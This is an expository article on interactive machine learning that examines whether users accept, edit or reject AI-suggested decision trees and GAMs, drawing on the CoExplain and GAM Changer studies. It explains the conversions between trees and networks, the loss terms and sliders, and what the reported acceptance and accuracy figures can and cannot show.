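# Whether users refine or accept AI-suggested models in interactive machine learning

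## What the system suggests and what the user can do with it

In interactive machine learning, a person and a program build a predictive model in short rounds. The person gives some input, the program updates the model, and the person looks at the updated model before giving more. Some systems also suggest a single label, a rule or an entire model, which the user can accept or reject. How much of the finished model comes from the user, and whether that part helps, depends on how the user responds to these suggestions.

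### A small model and its data

A predictive model uses the known facts of a case to guess an unknown one. A decision tree, for example, is a predictive model in the form of a flowchart. Suppose a tree predicts whether a person's income is high or low. If the person works 40 hours a week or fewer, the tree predicts low income. If the person works more than 40 hours, it predicts high income when their education level, on a numerical scale, is above 12, and low income otherwise. The 40 and the 12 are called thresholds.

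A learning program picks such questions and thresholds from training data, in this case records of people whose incomes the builder already knows. It tries many thresholds and keeps the ones that sort the records best. The builder can't use the same records to judge how good the tree is. Suppose they include five people aged 51 who work long hours, have degrees and earn little. Adding a third question, whether the person is exactly 51, would classify all five correctly but misclassify most new 51-year-olds who work long hours and have degrees. This is called overfitting, which means that the tree fits accidents of the training data and does worse on new cases.

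Builders therefore set some records aside. They use validation data to choose between candidate models, such as a tree with two questions and a tree with six. They use held-out data for neither training nor choosing, and held-out accuracy is the share of correct predictions on those data. This separation is easy to lose when a user edits the model. A user who checks the same cases after every edit, and keeps the edits that raise the score, is using those cases as validation data, however the interface labels them.

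The target distribution is the population of cases on which the finished model has to work, which here means the people whose incomes the tree should predict. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) split a well-known income dataset by gender, using one part to produce the background rules given to participants and the other to train the AI. The two parts differed in both the people's attributes and the proportion of high earners, so a tree that suited one could do badly on the other. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the population is specified.

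### One round, and the slow cycle it replaces

*A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning* (Dudley and Kristensson, 2018) describes the interactive process as a tight "set-and-check" loop. The user supplies information, the model changes, and the user compares the change with what they wanted. Crayons, an early system from 2003, did this with images. Users painted a few strokes to mark foreground and background, the program classified every pixel, and users painted more strokes where the classification was wrong.

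CoExplain, the experimental tree editor that Chen and colleagues built, adds suggestions to the same loop. In one log from the income task, the participant drew a tree that got 66.02% of cases right. CoExplain proposed four edits that raised accuracy to 71.77%. The participant accepted them and then made further changes, after which accuracy fell to 68.64%. A second suggestion raised it to 71.89%, and the participant accepted it and edited the tree again, which left accuracy at 71.77%. A third suggestion raised it to 73.77%, and the participant accepted it and declared the tree finished.

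Both times, the participant's own edits lowered the displayed score, first by about three points and then by a tenth of a point. The edits were not necessarily mistakes, because the interface computes the score on the training set, where removing a useful rule and removing one that only fits a chance pattern can both lower it. The edits also gave the program a new starting point, from which it produced a tree that scored higher than either of its earlier proposals.

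Before such tools, specialists built the model and other people commented on it. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a project in which machine-learning practitioners worked with biochemists on a taxonomy of proteins. The practitioners would divide the protein structures into clusters and take the result to a meeting, where the biochemists would object that two proteins did not belong together or that a cluster was too small. The practitioners then adjusted the parameters to respect the objections and computed new clusters for the next meeting. This process was so inefficient that the frustrated practitioners developed algorithms that let people inspect many alternative clusterings in a single sitting.

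In the slow version, the biochemists had plenty of influence but couldn't try an objection and immediately see its effect. Amershi and colleagues therefore define interactive updates as rapid, focused on one aspect of the model, and incremental, meaning that no single update changes the model drastically. When a program suggests a whole new tree, the update is still rapid but is neither focused nor incremental, so the user can no longer trace a change in the predictions to one thing they did.

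### Suggestions from a label to a pipeline

Suggestions differ greatly in how much of the model they touch. On the income tree, from small to large, they look like this.

| Suggestion | Example on the income tree | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Mark one training record as "high income" | One record; the tree moves only if retraining shifts a question or threshold |
| Feature | Use investment gains as well | The facts available for questions |
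| Threshold | Ask about 36 hours in place of 40 | Predictions for people between the two values |
| Rule structure | Ask about education first and add a branch for age | The route of every case through the tree |
| Complete pipeline | Clean the data differently and fit another kind of model | Everything, including the steps before the model |

The rows are only roughly in order, since a threshold at the top of a decision tree applies to every case, while a new branch at the bottom may apply to only a few. Some inputs don't fit neatly into one row, especially hyperparameters, which are settings of the learning program, such as the maximum depth of a tree.

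Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, coded 184 papers on tools that combine machine learning with interactive graphics. In 36 cases, users conveyed their knowledge mainly through labels. Where the tools served to steer a model's development, the most common action was adjusting hyperparameters (39 workflows), followed by modifying features (28), selecting samples (25) and editing data (20). These counts cover what published systems reported, so they don't measure how often an individual user takes each action, or whether the idea came from the user or the program. About 15% of the papers reported no user action on the model; their tools mainly helped people understand it.

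Users also ask for different amounts of help. Chen and colleagues first gave 14 students a rule editor with no AI assistance, and help with thresholds was among the most frequent requests. The students had opinions about which attributes mattered and in what order, but little idea where to set the cut-offs. Some also wanted advice on structure, as long as it kept the core of their own tree. CoExplain therefore offers one kind of suggestion that adjusts only thresholds and another that can add, remove and rearrange questions.

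### Six responses

*Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, a 2025 scoping review, separates users who alter AI output directly from gatekeepers who accept or reject it. This division is too coarse for model building because one person may do both to the same suggestion within a minute. At least six responses are worth distinguishing.

Suppose the program proposes lowering the hours threshold in the income tree from 40 to 36 and adding a question about age. The user can reject the proposal, which leaves the tree unchanged. In some systems, however, passing over a suggestion can also train the model. Dudley and Kristensson describe ReGroup, a tool for sorting social-network contacts into groups, which treated a skipped contact as evidence that the contact did not belong in the group.

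Whole acceptance means taking the suggestion exactly as it stands, including both the 36 hours and the age question. Users can have a considered reason for accepting. One of Chen and colleagues' participants was glad when CoExplain changed an age threshold in an income tree from 38 to 40, because the round number gave a clearer cut-off. Accepting can also take almost no effort. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) reports a study with 74 healthcare experts in which one version of the system let experts review automated corrections to the training data and approve the method with a single action, whether or not they had studied the corrections.

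With partial editing, the user keeps some of the proposal and changes or drops the rest, for instance by adding the age question but leaving the hours at 40. CoExplain makes this possible by showing its tree next to the user's own. Such an edit does not prove independent judgement, because seeing a value can pull a person's later judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. A user who would have written 45 hours unprompted may see 36, find it too low, and settle on 38. The log records this as a correction, although 38 is much closer to the program's value than to the one the user would have chosen alone.

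A user may also accept the whole suggestion and edit it afterwards, as the participant with the 73.77% tree did in two rounds. The final tree can be identical to one made by partial editing, but the recorded actions differ. Counting clicks on the accept button would show full agreement, even though comparing the suggestion with the finished tree would show disagreement.

The user can also constrain the program and ask for a new suggestion. On the income tree, this might mean locking the 40-hour threshold and requesting a new proposal for the rest. CoExplain allows such locks, and it has two sliders that set how closely the new tree should match the user's tree in predictions and in structure. One participant set structural similarity to the minimum because he saw no need for the AI to stick to his layout. Another wanted both settings high so that an attribute he believed in would survive.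 Both shaped the new suggestion without editing a rule, so a record of edits alone would miss their influence.

The last response is to finalise, which means declaring the current model finished so that someone can use or score it. The task has no fixed end point. Dudley and Kristensson contrast model training with designing a machine part, which is complete once the designer has specified it fully, whereas training a model to perfect accuracy may be impossible or even undesirable. A user may therefore finalise because the tree is good, time is short, or the suggestions have stopped changing much. Finalising can be reversible in practice, and being able to go back appears to matter to people. When Amershi and colleagues added undo and a visible history to an image-classification tool, people used them and reached better final models in the same time.

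### Editing a model is different from taking advice

Many more studies examine people who receive AI advice about single cases. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed over 80 such papers, in which a system offers a prediction and the person follows or ignores it. Income prediction is a recurring task in both kinds of study, which makes them look more similar than they are. The survey excludes tasks whose purpose is to debug or otherwise improve the model. Studies of such tasks are scarce. Raees, Meijerink and colleagues (2024), in *From Explainable to Interactive AI*, found that only a handful of the studies they reviewed let users modify how the AI works.

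A loan officer who overrides the income tree for one applicant changes one prediction. If she lowers the hours threshold to 36, she changes the prediction for every well-educated person who works between 37 and 40 hours, now and in future. When an edit flips *n* predictions in a held-out set of *N* cases, and *k* of those predictions were wrong before, the tree gains *k* correct answers and loses *n* − *k*, so its accuracy changes by (2*k* − *n*)/*N*. With 10,000 cases, 600 flips and 330 former errors, accuracy rises by 0.6 of a percentage point. With 270 former errors, it falls by the same amount. An edit can therefore correct the prediction for the applicant who prompted it and still make the tree less accurate overall.

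This is one reason findings about advice do not automatically apply to model edits. A person judging one case can use facts about it that were not available to the model. To judge an edit, she needs some idea of all the other cases it will affect, and knowing one applicant well is little help with that. The measures also differ. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) found that 73.9% of participants who could adjust a model's predictions chose to rely on the model, against 51.1% of those who could not. This is decent evidence that some control makes people more willing to use an algorithm, but participants adjusted only the model's outputs, and their willingness to use it does not show whether they would improve its rules.

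Some forecasting research is more relevant. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews research on letting people choose the model or its parameters, and reports that they do not always pick the best model but are often good at avoiding the worst. If the same held for trees, users might be more useful for rejecting bad suggestions than for refining good ones. This is a guess, because choosing among finished models is simpler than editing one.

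Corrections to single outputs fall between the two. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews systems in which people correct the outlines that a program draws around objects in images. The same brush mark may fix the current image, train a model for later images, or do both, and success at one does not show success at the other. One of the systems updates its network's parameters after a correction, but only for the current image. Likewise, a user who changes "low" to "high" for one person has edited the income model only if the correction is used to train it.

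The evidence has to show both whether the user changed anything and whether the change made the model better for its purpose. Logs can settle the first if they keep the suggestion, the user's edits and the finished model. The second requires held-out accuracy on the target distribution for the tree with and without the user's changes. Heavy editing can make a tree worse, and a user may be right to leave a sound suggestion alone. The participant who went from 66.02% to 73.77% plainly edited the tree, but the percentages on the screen cannot show whether those edits made it better at predicting the incomes of people outside the training set.

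## How a model is made editable

The participant whose income tree reached 73.77% worked on a flowchart throughout, but CoExplain's suggestions came from a neural network that the interface hid. A neural network is a chain of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds an adjustable constant (the bias) and passes the result through a fixed function. Training changes the weights and biases in many small steps, each chosen to lower the error on the training data. This tends to produce accurate models, but hardly anyone could purposefully edit the resulting numbers. People can read and rewrite a tree, but a program can't train it in the same way because a question can't be added in small steps.

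CoExplain gets around this by turning a network into a tree for the user to read, and the user's tree into a network that it can train. After training, it converts the network back into a tree, which it suggests to the user.

### From network to tree

The conversion into a tree, known as distillation, fits the tree to the network's predictions rather than the recorded outcomes. If the records show that a person earns little but the network predicts a high income, the tree learns "high". Chen and colleagues wanted the tree to describe the network, mistakes included, so they tuned its depth to match the network as closely as possible. Across 350 trials in their experiment, tree and network agreed on 97.5% of income cases, 96.8% of house-price cases and 96.5% of heart-disease cases, so the user reads a close approximation of the network.

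Such close agreement is easier to reach with small models. To keep the trees readable, Chen and colleagues limited them to four levels and 16 end points, which kept the networks to about 150 neurons. An unpruned tree with ten levels can correspond to a network of 20,460 neurons. A computer can still train a network that large, but Chen and colleagues expect people would have to edit it in separate modules.

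### From tree to network

The opposite conversion, parsing, copies the tree's logic into a network. For example, the income tree from the previous section predicts high income only for people who work more than 40 hours and have an education level above 12. Parsing turns each test into a pair of neurons, one for "yes" and one for "no". The "yes" neuron for hours has a weight of 1 and a bias of −40, so it computes hours minus 40 and gives 1 if the result is positive. The "no" neuron computes 40 minus hours. The threshold is therefore a bias in the network, which training can adjust.

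Each route through the tree becomes a neuron that combines the tests along the way. If *p* and *q* are the values of two tests, 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron computes max(0, *p* + *q* − 1). The result is 1 if both tests are true and 0 otherwise, so the neuron works as AND. Two routes in this tree end in "low", one for short hours and one for long hours with little education. The output neuron for "low" works as OR by adding the values of the two routes and capping the total at 1, or min(1, sum).

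For a person who works 45 hours and has education level 13, the network computes the following values.

| Neuron | Hard tests | Smooth tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hours above 40 | 1 | 0.993 |
| Hours not above 40 | 0 | 0.007 |
| Education above 12 | 1 | 0.731 |
| Education not above 12 | 0 | 0.269 |
| Route: long hours AND more education | 1 | 0.724 |
| Route: long hours AND less education | 0 | 0.262 |
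| Route: short hours | 0 | 0.007 |
| Output "high" | 1 | 0.724 |
| Output "low" | 0 | 0.269 |

Training requires the right-hand column because a hard test jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold and is flat everywhere else. Moving the threshold from 40 to 40.1 doesn't change the result for this person, so it gives no indication of which way to adjust the threshold. CoExplain replaces the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is the distance from the threshold. The formulas for AND and OR accept the curve's intermediate values because they come from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

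Suppose the records show that this person has a low income. Raising the education threshold from 12 to 12.1 lowers the "high" output from 0.724 to 0.704, while raising the hours threshold to 40.1 lowers it by less than 0.001. The education threshold has more effect because this person is close to it, so training on this record would move it much further than the hours threshold.

Chen and colleagues call the parse exact, which is true of the hard tests. With smooth tests, and the weights of 1 in their equations, a person with education level 13 who works 40.5 hours gets 0.354 for "high" and 0.378 for "low", although the user's tree predicts "high". A steeper curve would confine such disagreements to a narrower band around the threshold, but the network can still differ slightly from the user's tree before any training.

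Training may fail to correct a badly placed threshold. Say the user sets the hours threshold at 60 when most high earners work about 45. For a well-educated person who works 45 hours, the smooth hours test is practically 0 and the AND is exactly 0, and a small move of the threshold changes neither noticeably. If hours enter the network in raw units, as they do here, only people who work close to 60 hours influence the threshold. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) shows that the slope of this AND is zero for up to half of its possible inputs. The requirement for a usable slope is stricter on longer routes. According to *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), an AND of *n* tests keeps a usable slope when their values sum to more than *n* − 1, so a route with four tests needs a total above 3. A suggestion that leaves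 a threshold unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the user chose it well.

### Two kinds of suggestion

Once the user's decision tree has been converted into a neural network, CoExplain can retrain all or part of the network. To suggest only new thresholds, it trains the biases that contain them and freezes everything else. Chen and colleagues call this threshold enhancement. If the user locks a threshold of 40, CoExplain also freezes the two biases that contain it, so the threshold can't change.

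Topology enhancement, which can also change the questions and their order, trains all the weights and biases, including those of spare neurons. CoExplain adds these neurons during parsing with weights and biases of zero, so they do nothing at first. Training can put them to use, for instance as a question about age. It can also drop attributes, and one participant objected that suggestions for the house-price tree had dropped bathrooms and bedrooms.

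Locks are weaker in this mode. Chen and colleagues could have frozen the locked rules, but they thought this might restrict training too much and keep accuracy low. CoExplain instead penalizes changes to locked rules more than changes to other rules, so a locked 40-hour question can still change if that improves the rest of the model enough. Distillation adds some uncertainty too, because CoExplain fits a new tree to the network's predictions after each batch of training records, and this step does not itself require the new tree to include the user's questions.

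### Counting the edits between two trees

To penalise changes in structure, CoExplain measures the difference between two trees by their tree edit distance. *Revisiting the tree edit distance and its backtracing* (Paaßen, 2018) defines this as the minimum number of nodes that one must replace, delete or insert to turn one tree into the other. Both questions and end points count as nodes.

Take the suggestion from the previous section, which lowers the hours threshold from 40 to 36 and adds a question about age. Suppose the age question comes after the education question, so that well-educated people with long hours get "high" only if they are over 30. Getting from the old tree to the new one takes three edits:

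1. Replace "hours above 40" with "hours above 36".
2. Insert "age above 30" just above the end point "high".
3. Insert a new end point "low" for people who are 30 or younger.

The distance is 3, although a user would probably describe the suggestion as two changes. Paaßen also describes a general version in which some edits count more than others, and CoExplain's penalty for locked rules works this way. If changing the locked hours question counted as five edits, the same suggestion would have a distance of 7.

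Edit distance is a poor measure of how much the predictions change. A tree that splits on education first and hours second, with the same thresholds, makes the same predictions as the original, although it is two edits away. Moving the hours threshold from 40 to 10 takes only one edit but could change the prediction for a large share of well-educated people. Keeping the predictions and keeping the layout are therefore different goals for a user, and CoExplain uses a separate training term for each.

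### The loss and the two sliders

The quantity that training tries to make small is known as the loss. For topology enhancement it has three parts:

L = L_data + λ_b L_behaviour + λ_t L_topology

L_data penalises the network for predictions that differ from the recorded outcomes. L_behaviour penalises the suggested tree for predictions that differ from those of the user's tree, whether or not the user's tree was right. L_topology penalises differences in structure between the two trees, measured by edit distance. The weights λ_b and λ_t set how much L_behaviour and L_topology count relative to L_data.

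Suppose one candidate tree is one edit away from the user's, with a data loss of 0.50 and a behaviour loss of 0.10. Another is four edits away, with losses of 0.45 and 0.30. Let λ_b be 0.1, and let each edit add one unit of topology loss. If λ_t is 0.005, the totals are 0.515 and 0.500, and the four-edit tree wins because it fits the data better. If λ_t is 0.03, the totals are 0.54 and 0.60, and the one-edit tree wins.

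The user controls the suggestion with two sliders. The slider for prediction similarity sets λ_b, and the slider for structure similarity sets λ_t. Moving the structure slider up increases the penalty on every edit, so an edit is kept only if it brings a larger gain elsewhere. No slider controls L_data, so the user can only reduce the data's influence relative to the tree they drew. Chen and colleagues explain the direction of these settings but publish no scale for them. A participant who moved the structure slider halfway could not know how much added accuracy would now justify one edit, and had to try a setting and look at the resulting tree.

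The third term is also difficult to train on, because edit distance changes in whole steps and fitting a tree is not a smooth operation, so there is no slope to follow towards a smaller distance. CoExplain therefore trains an additional predictor to estimate the distance from the network's weights. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) similarly trained networks that small trees could imitate, using a second network to estimate the average path length through the tree. In Chen and colleagues' published formula, however, L_topology is the squared error of the estimated distance. Taken literally, this rewards a correct estimate however large the distance is. Keeping the suggested tree close to the user's would also require reducing the distance itself, and the formula has no step for this. The software may include one, but the formula alone is not enough to determine how firmly the structure slider holds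 a suggestion to the user's layout.

Chen and colleagues also tried using a language model to edit trees. They gave it an income tree in text form and asked it to improve accuracy while keeping changes minimal. The model lowered the education cut-off from 13 to 12 and added a question about age. In one branch it called the working-hours attribute "hours-per-week", a name not used in the original tree, so a program has to check the reply before parsing it. The request for minimal changes also has no numerical weight, so the user cannot tighten it by a known amount.

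### Editing the learned model directly

Four years before CoExplain, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, presented GAM Changer, an editor that needs no conversion because people can read and edit the learned model as it stands. The model is a generalized additive model (GAM), which is a sum of one curve per feature:

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

Here β₀ is a constant, each curve *f* turns the value of one feature into a score, and *g* links the sum to the prediction. Some versions add terms for pairs of features. When the outcome is yes or no, the sum is the log odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". Suppose the constant in a model of death from pneumonia is −2, a patient's age contributes 0.5 and asthma contributes −0.2. The sum is −1.7, which corresponds to a risk of about 15%. Setting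 the asthma score to zero raises the sum to −1.5 and the risk to about 18%. The edit leaves all the other curves unchanged.

Wang and colleagues applied the tool to a real pneumonia model, trained on 14,199 patients. Its age curve rose abruptly between 86 and 87, where the predicted likelihood of death increased by 4.89%. The physician on the team had no medical reason to expect such a jump, and the team worried that patients just under 87 might miss care they needed. On a video call with the physician and two other researchers, a machine-learning researcher selected the ages from 81 to 87 and clicked a button that draws a straight line between the two ends, so that the predicted risk rises gradually. An earlier paper, *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), had presented this case as a hypothetical scenario.

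In GAM Changer, the learned model is the suggestion. Users can accept it whole by saving the trained curves unchanged, or edit part of it by reshaping some of them. The program recomputes the accuracy after an edit but doesn't retrain the model or propose a new curve. Users have firmer control than in topology enhancement because each curve keeps the shape they give it, but no further suggestion brings a poor edit back in line with the data.

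The tool relies on feedback to catch such edits. It shows accuracy for all loaded records, for the selected range or for one subgroup, keeps a history that users can reverse, and requires them to confirm every edit before saving. The pneumonia model also gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger, and the team raised the oldest group's score to match that of slightly younger patients. The model then made two fewer correct predictions on 5,000 records, a drop in accuracy of 0.0004. The edit affected 28 people, disproportionately women. In 2021, Wang and colleagues thought the edited model would probably do better on new patients, but they reported no test of this.

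In the training data, people with asthma died of pneumonia less often, probably because they received care earlier. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to admit, asthmatic patients could lose the care that made them look safe. The team therefore removed the effect of asthma from the model. The edited model would probably be less accurate on held-out records from the old system of care, but a proper test would need patients whose care depends on the model.

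*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) describes a program that approximates the set of all generalized additive models (GAMs) that predict about equally well, then checks whether the user's preferred curve belongs to it. In a diabetes model, the risk curve jumped at a blood pressure of about 60. The program could meet a request for a steadily falling curve from within the set. It could not meet a request to remove the jump by raising the part to its left, so it returned the closest curve it could find, which still had a small jump. The user learns that this particular edit conflicts with the data, which neither a slider position nor a single accuracy figure would show.

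### What seven data scientists can show

Wang and colleagues evaluated GAM Changer with seven data scientists, recruited by advertising on the issue board of a popular GAM software library. All seven had built GAMs at work. After an eight-minute tutorial, each used a session of about an hour to edit a model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay. On average, they rated the tool 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use, 5.86 for ease of understanding and 7.00 for enjoyment.

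This is reasonable evidence that experienced users can operate the tool after a short introduction. It is weaker evidence of how much other people would like it, since volunteers from that board were probably already interested in GAMs. The study had no comparison group, and Wang and colleagues did not report whether the edited loan models predicted better on held-out data. The number of edits also does not measure how readily people edit unprompted. Participants could edit as they saw fit, but they worked from a list of suggested tasks that named particular changes, such as raising the score of applicants with little debt.

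In that task, the model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than those with slightly more. Five of the seven participants thought the pattern made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five removed it anyway, one to make the relationship run in a single direction and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. A third was uncomfortable with raising these applicants' scores and would have consulted finance experts first. A fourth kept the trend but smoothed out small bumps as overfitting. The two who removed the pattern had both said that, in their own jobs, they had to fix counterintuitive patterns because lenders must explain their decisions to applicants.

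## How often users accept, edit and reject suggestions

All seven data scientists in the GAM Changer study started from a learned model, so nobody knows what they would have built without one. Chen and colleagues compared CoExplain users with two other groups, one that could read the AI's tree but not change it and one that wrote and edited trees without suggestions. Their experiment is the most direct evidence on how people respond when a program proposes changes to a model they are building, but it is small, and some of its measures count things other than improvements to the model.

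### Editing without suggestions

Before CoExplain existed, Chen and colleagues had 14 students try a plain rule editor in what they call an elicitation study. In an hour, each student wrote trees to predict whether a person's income is high, whether a house is expensive and whether a person has a high risk of heart disease. For each task, they received a guideline rule, a ready-made tree that served as background knowledge. The editor showed the accuracy of each tree they drew. Chen and colleagues asked them to think aloud and to write rules they understood and agreed with, while trying to raise the accuracy.

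These aims often conflicted. The guideline rules scored higher than the students' own trees, but most students preferred to write trees that followed their own reasoning. One student found that her choices became less logical the more she attended to accuracy. Another followed the guideline for house prices only because she agreed that a large living area and a good grade should mean a high price. A third ignored the guidelines because they made no sense to him.

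Most students revised their trees several times, and many still couldn't reach an accuracy that satisfied them. One abandoned her tree after four rounds and started another. Two others rebuilt theirs late in the task, when small changes had stopped helping. People in this position have good reason to welcome suggestions, as long as they can still recognise the tree as their own.

### Three groups and a deliberate mismatch

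For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues recruited 43 participants aged 19 to 30 through a university mailing list. They report randomly assigning 15 people to a read-only condition, 14 to manual editing and 14 to co-editing with CoExplain. Each person did all three tasks in random order under a single condition, in a session of about an hour.

Chen and colleagues divided each of the three datasets into two parts. One part, the guideline data, supplied the guideline rule, and the other trained the AI. They split the income and heart-disease data by gender, and the houses by whether they were more than 50 years old. Participants therefore started with knowledge that fitted one population, while the AI had learned from another. They compare this to textbook knowledge that doesn't transfer directly to practice. They also warned participants that both the guideline rule and the AI could be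 wrong.

The size and kind of mismatch varied across the three tasks. The two groups of houses had the largest difference in attributes but similar proportions of expensive houses. The heart-disease data had the smallest difference in attributes but the largest difference in the proportion of people with the disease. An average over the three tasks therefore combines rather different problems.

In the two editing groups, participants wrote a tree, which the AI then used to make predictions. All participants went through 20 cases per task. For each case, they guessed the AI's prediction without seeing its tree, guessed again with the tree in view, and then saw both the prediction and the correct answer. Editors could revise their tree along the way. The goal in the written instructions was to understand the AI and anticipate its predictions. That goal gives participants a reason to accept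 a short, clear tree and less reason to ask how well it would work on new people.

The manual editors may have been the same 14 students who took part in the elicitation study. Chen and colleagues label both groups E1 to E14 and write that the elicitation group's predictions enter the analysis of the main experiment. If they were the same people, the manual editors thought aloud as they worked, which takes time, and it is hard to see how all 43 participants were randomly assigned. This uncertainty weakens the comparison between manual editing and co-editing, especially on speed.

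### Fewer edits, fewer rounds

Co-editors made an average of 9.00 edit operations per tree, compared with 14.05 in the manual-editing group. They also needed fewer rounds (1.59 compared with 3.62) and 53% less time (3.36 minutes compared with 7.18). All three differences were large and statistically significant. Thinking aloud may have slowed the manual editors down, but it would not as easily explain why they needed more than twice as many rounds.

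The 9.00 operations include those used to write the first tree, before CoExplain had proposed anything, so they don't measure how much people changed the suggestions. Even a tree with three questions takes several operations to build. A breakdown by round shows that most operations in both groups changed the tree's structure, and that threshold edits came later, as minor refinements. Manual editors made more threshold edits and kept making them in later rounds. The suggestions probably replaced much of this late adjustment, which was the part the elicitation group had found hardest.

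The trees took an average of 1.59 rounds each, so few could have involved long exchanges. At least two in five were finished in a single round, because if fewer than 41% had been, the rest would have taken two or more rounds and pushed the average above 1.59.

### What the acceptance rate counts

Chen and colleagues report that participants accepted 89.74% of "enhancement edits". They mention the figure once, in their discussion of participants' ratings, and don't state how many edits or suggestions it covers. Because one suggestion can contain several edits, the share of edits accepted can differ from the share of suggestions accepted. For example, a user who accepts nine suggestions that each move one threshold, and rejects a tenth that makes nine changes, has accepted 90% of the suggestions but only 50% of the edits.

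The smallest count that gives 89.74% is 35 out of 39, and any other total below about 300 has to be a multiple of 39, such as 78 or 117. Fourteen people worked on three trees each, at 1.59 rounds per tree, which makes about 67 rounds. So 39 could be the number of whole suggestions, and 78 or 117 could be the number of individual edits. The wording fits individual edits better. In that case the effective sample is smaller than the number of edits, because one click can accept all the edits in a suggestion.

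CoExplain also proposed changes only when a participant asked for them, and participants could first set the sliders or lock parts of the tree. A participant who expected a poor suggestion could choose not to ask, and this would not lower the acceptance rate. The rate also excludes any changes participants made to a tree after accepting a suggestion. It can't show whether participants accepted sound suggestions more often than flawed ones, because the experiment did not sort suggestions that way.

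Given these limits, the figure indicates only that these students usually accepted most of what CoExplain suggested when they asked for changes to a small tree of their own.

### Participant C15

The income tree that ended at 73.77% accuracy belonged to a co-editor labelled C15. The final screen showed 1,181 correct predictions, so the training set had 1,601 records, and the percentages in the log can be converted into numbers of people.

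| Step | Accuracy shown | Correct predictions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C15 writes a tree | 66.02% | 1,057 | |
| C15 accepts the first suggestion | 71.77% | 1,149 | +92 |
| C15 edits the tree | 68.64% | 1,099 | −50 |
| C15 accepts the second suggestion | 71.89% | 1,151 | +52 |
| C15 edits the tree | 71.77% | 1,149 | −2 |
| C15 accepts the third suggestion and finalises | 73.77% | 1,181 | +32 |

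Every suggestion raised the displayed accuracy and every set of edits lowered it. This pattern is likely however good the edits are, because CoExplain trains on the same records used to calculate the displayed accuracy. The second set of edits lost only two correct predictions out of 1,601, which isn't evidence that C15 made the tree worse.

It is harder to tell what the edits contributed. After the first set, CoExplain returned the tree to about its earlier accuracy, with 1,151 correct predictions compared with 1,149 before. After the second set, it gained another 32. C15's edits may have changed the tree in a way that let training improve it further, or another round of training might have gained the same 32 without them. Testing this would require running CoExplain again on the tree with 1,151 correct predictions, before the second set of edits, and the log contains no such run.

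C15 is not a typical participant either. Chen and colleagues count four rounds in this history, well above the average of 1.59. In the fourth, C15 only accepted the last suggestion and finalised the tree. If they counted all participants' rounds this way, a tree finished in one round contains no accepted suggestion, and the 89.74% comes from a smaller set of trees. The history shows how someone can accept every suggestion and still keep editing, but it is weak evidence of how often people do so.

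### Accuracy on two populations

Chen and colleagues tested the finished models on held-out data from both populations. They also measured how far each final tree was from the guideline rule, using the edit distance explained in the previous section.

| Average over the three tasks | Read-only | Manual editing | Co-editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the AI's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
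| Accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edits away from the guideline rule | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |

The read-only column shows the AI's performance alone, since participants couldn't change the model. The AI did well on the kind of data it had learned from and about as well as a coin toss on the other kind. On the original data, manually edited models scored 19.1 percentage points lower than the unedited AI, and the suggestions recovered about half of that loss. Chen and colleagues describe the co-editing result as near-optimal performance, which is generous because the co-edited models still scored nine points below the unedited AI.

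On the guideline data, the order reverses and both editing groups score more than 20 points above the unedited AI, but the main effect of condition was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues had set a strict threshold because they made up to 25 comparisons, and the effect of editing depended heavily on the task. They still interpreted the averages as clear improvements. The gap between editing and no editing is large enough to take seriously, but the 4.3-point difference between co-editing and manual editing is too small to show that suggestions helped on these data.

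There is a more basic difficulty with the guideline measures, which is that a participant could do well on them by copying. Someone who reproduced the guideline rule exactly would be zero edits away from it and would have a tree fitted to the guideline data. The manual editors' trees ended up only 3.13 edits away on average, so many of them must have stayed close to what they had received. (This is somewhat surprising if they were the elicitation group, many of whom deliberately departed from the guidelines.)

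The experiment shows that people can add a written rule to an AI that has learned something else, and that much of the rule remains when they accept suggestions. This is useful wherever the rule is right for the target distribution. The experiment doesn't show whether people would improve the model with their own knowledge, because the researchers supplied most of the knowledge.

### Predicting one's own rule

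Participants in both editing groups were also much better at predicting what the AI would do. Each cell in the table gives the share of correct guesses before participants saw the tree, followed by the share with the tree in view.

| Task | Read-only | Manual editing | Co-editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6%, then 77.1% | 80.6%, then 87.5% | 81.4%, then 91.9% |
| House price | 61.6%, then 61.9% | 82.5%, then 89.6% | 80.6%, then 87.6% |
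| Heart disease | 60.5%, then 74.4% | 89.2%, then 92.8% | 84.4%, then 93.9% |

Both groups did better than the read-only group by a statistically significant margin, and did not differ significantly from each other. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the generation effect, the psychological finding that people remember material better when they have produced it themselves. That may be part of the explanation, but editors also had an easier task, because they were predicting the decisions of an AI that followed a rule they had just written or approved. One manual editor said she knew the rule well because she had created it. Read-only participants had to learn an unfamiliar tree from a different population, while also having a guideline rule that often contradicted it.

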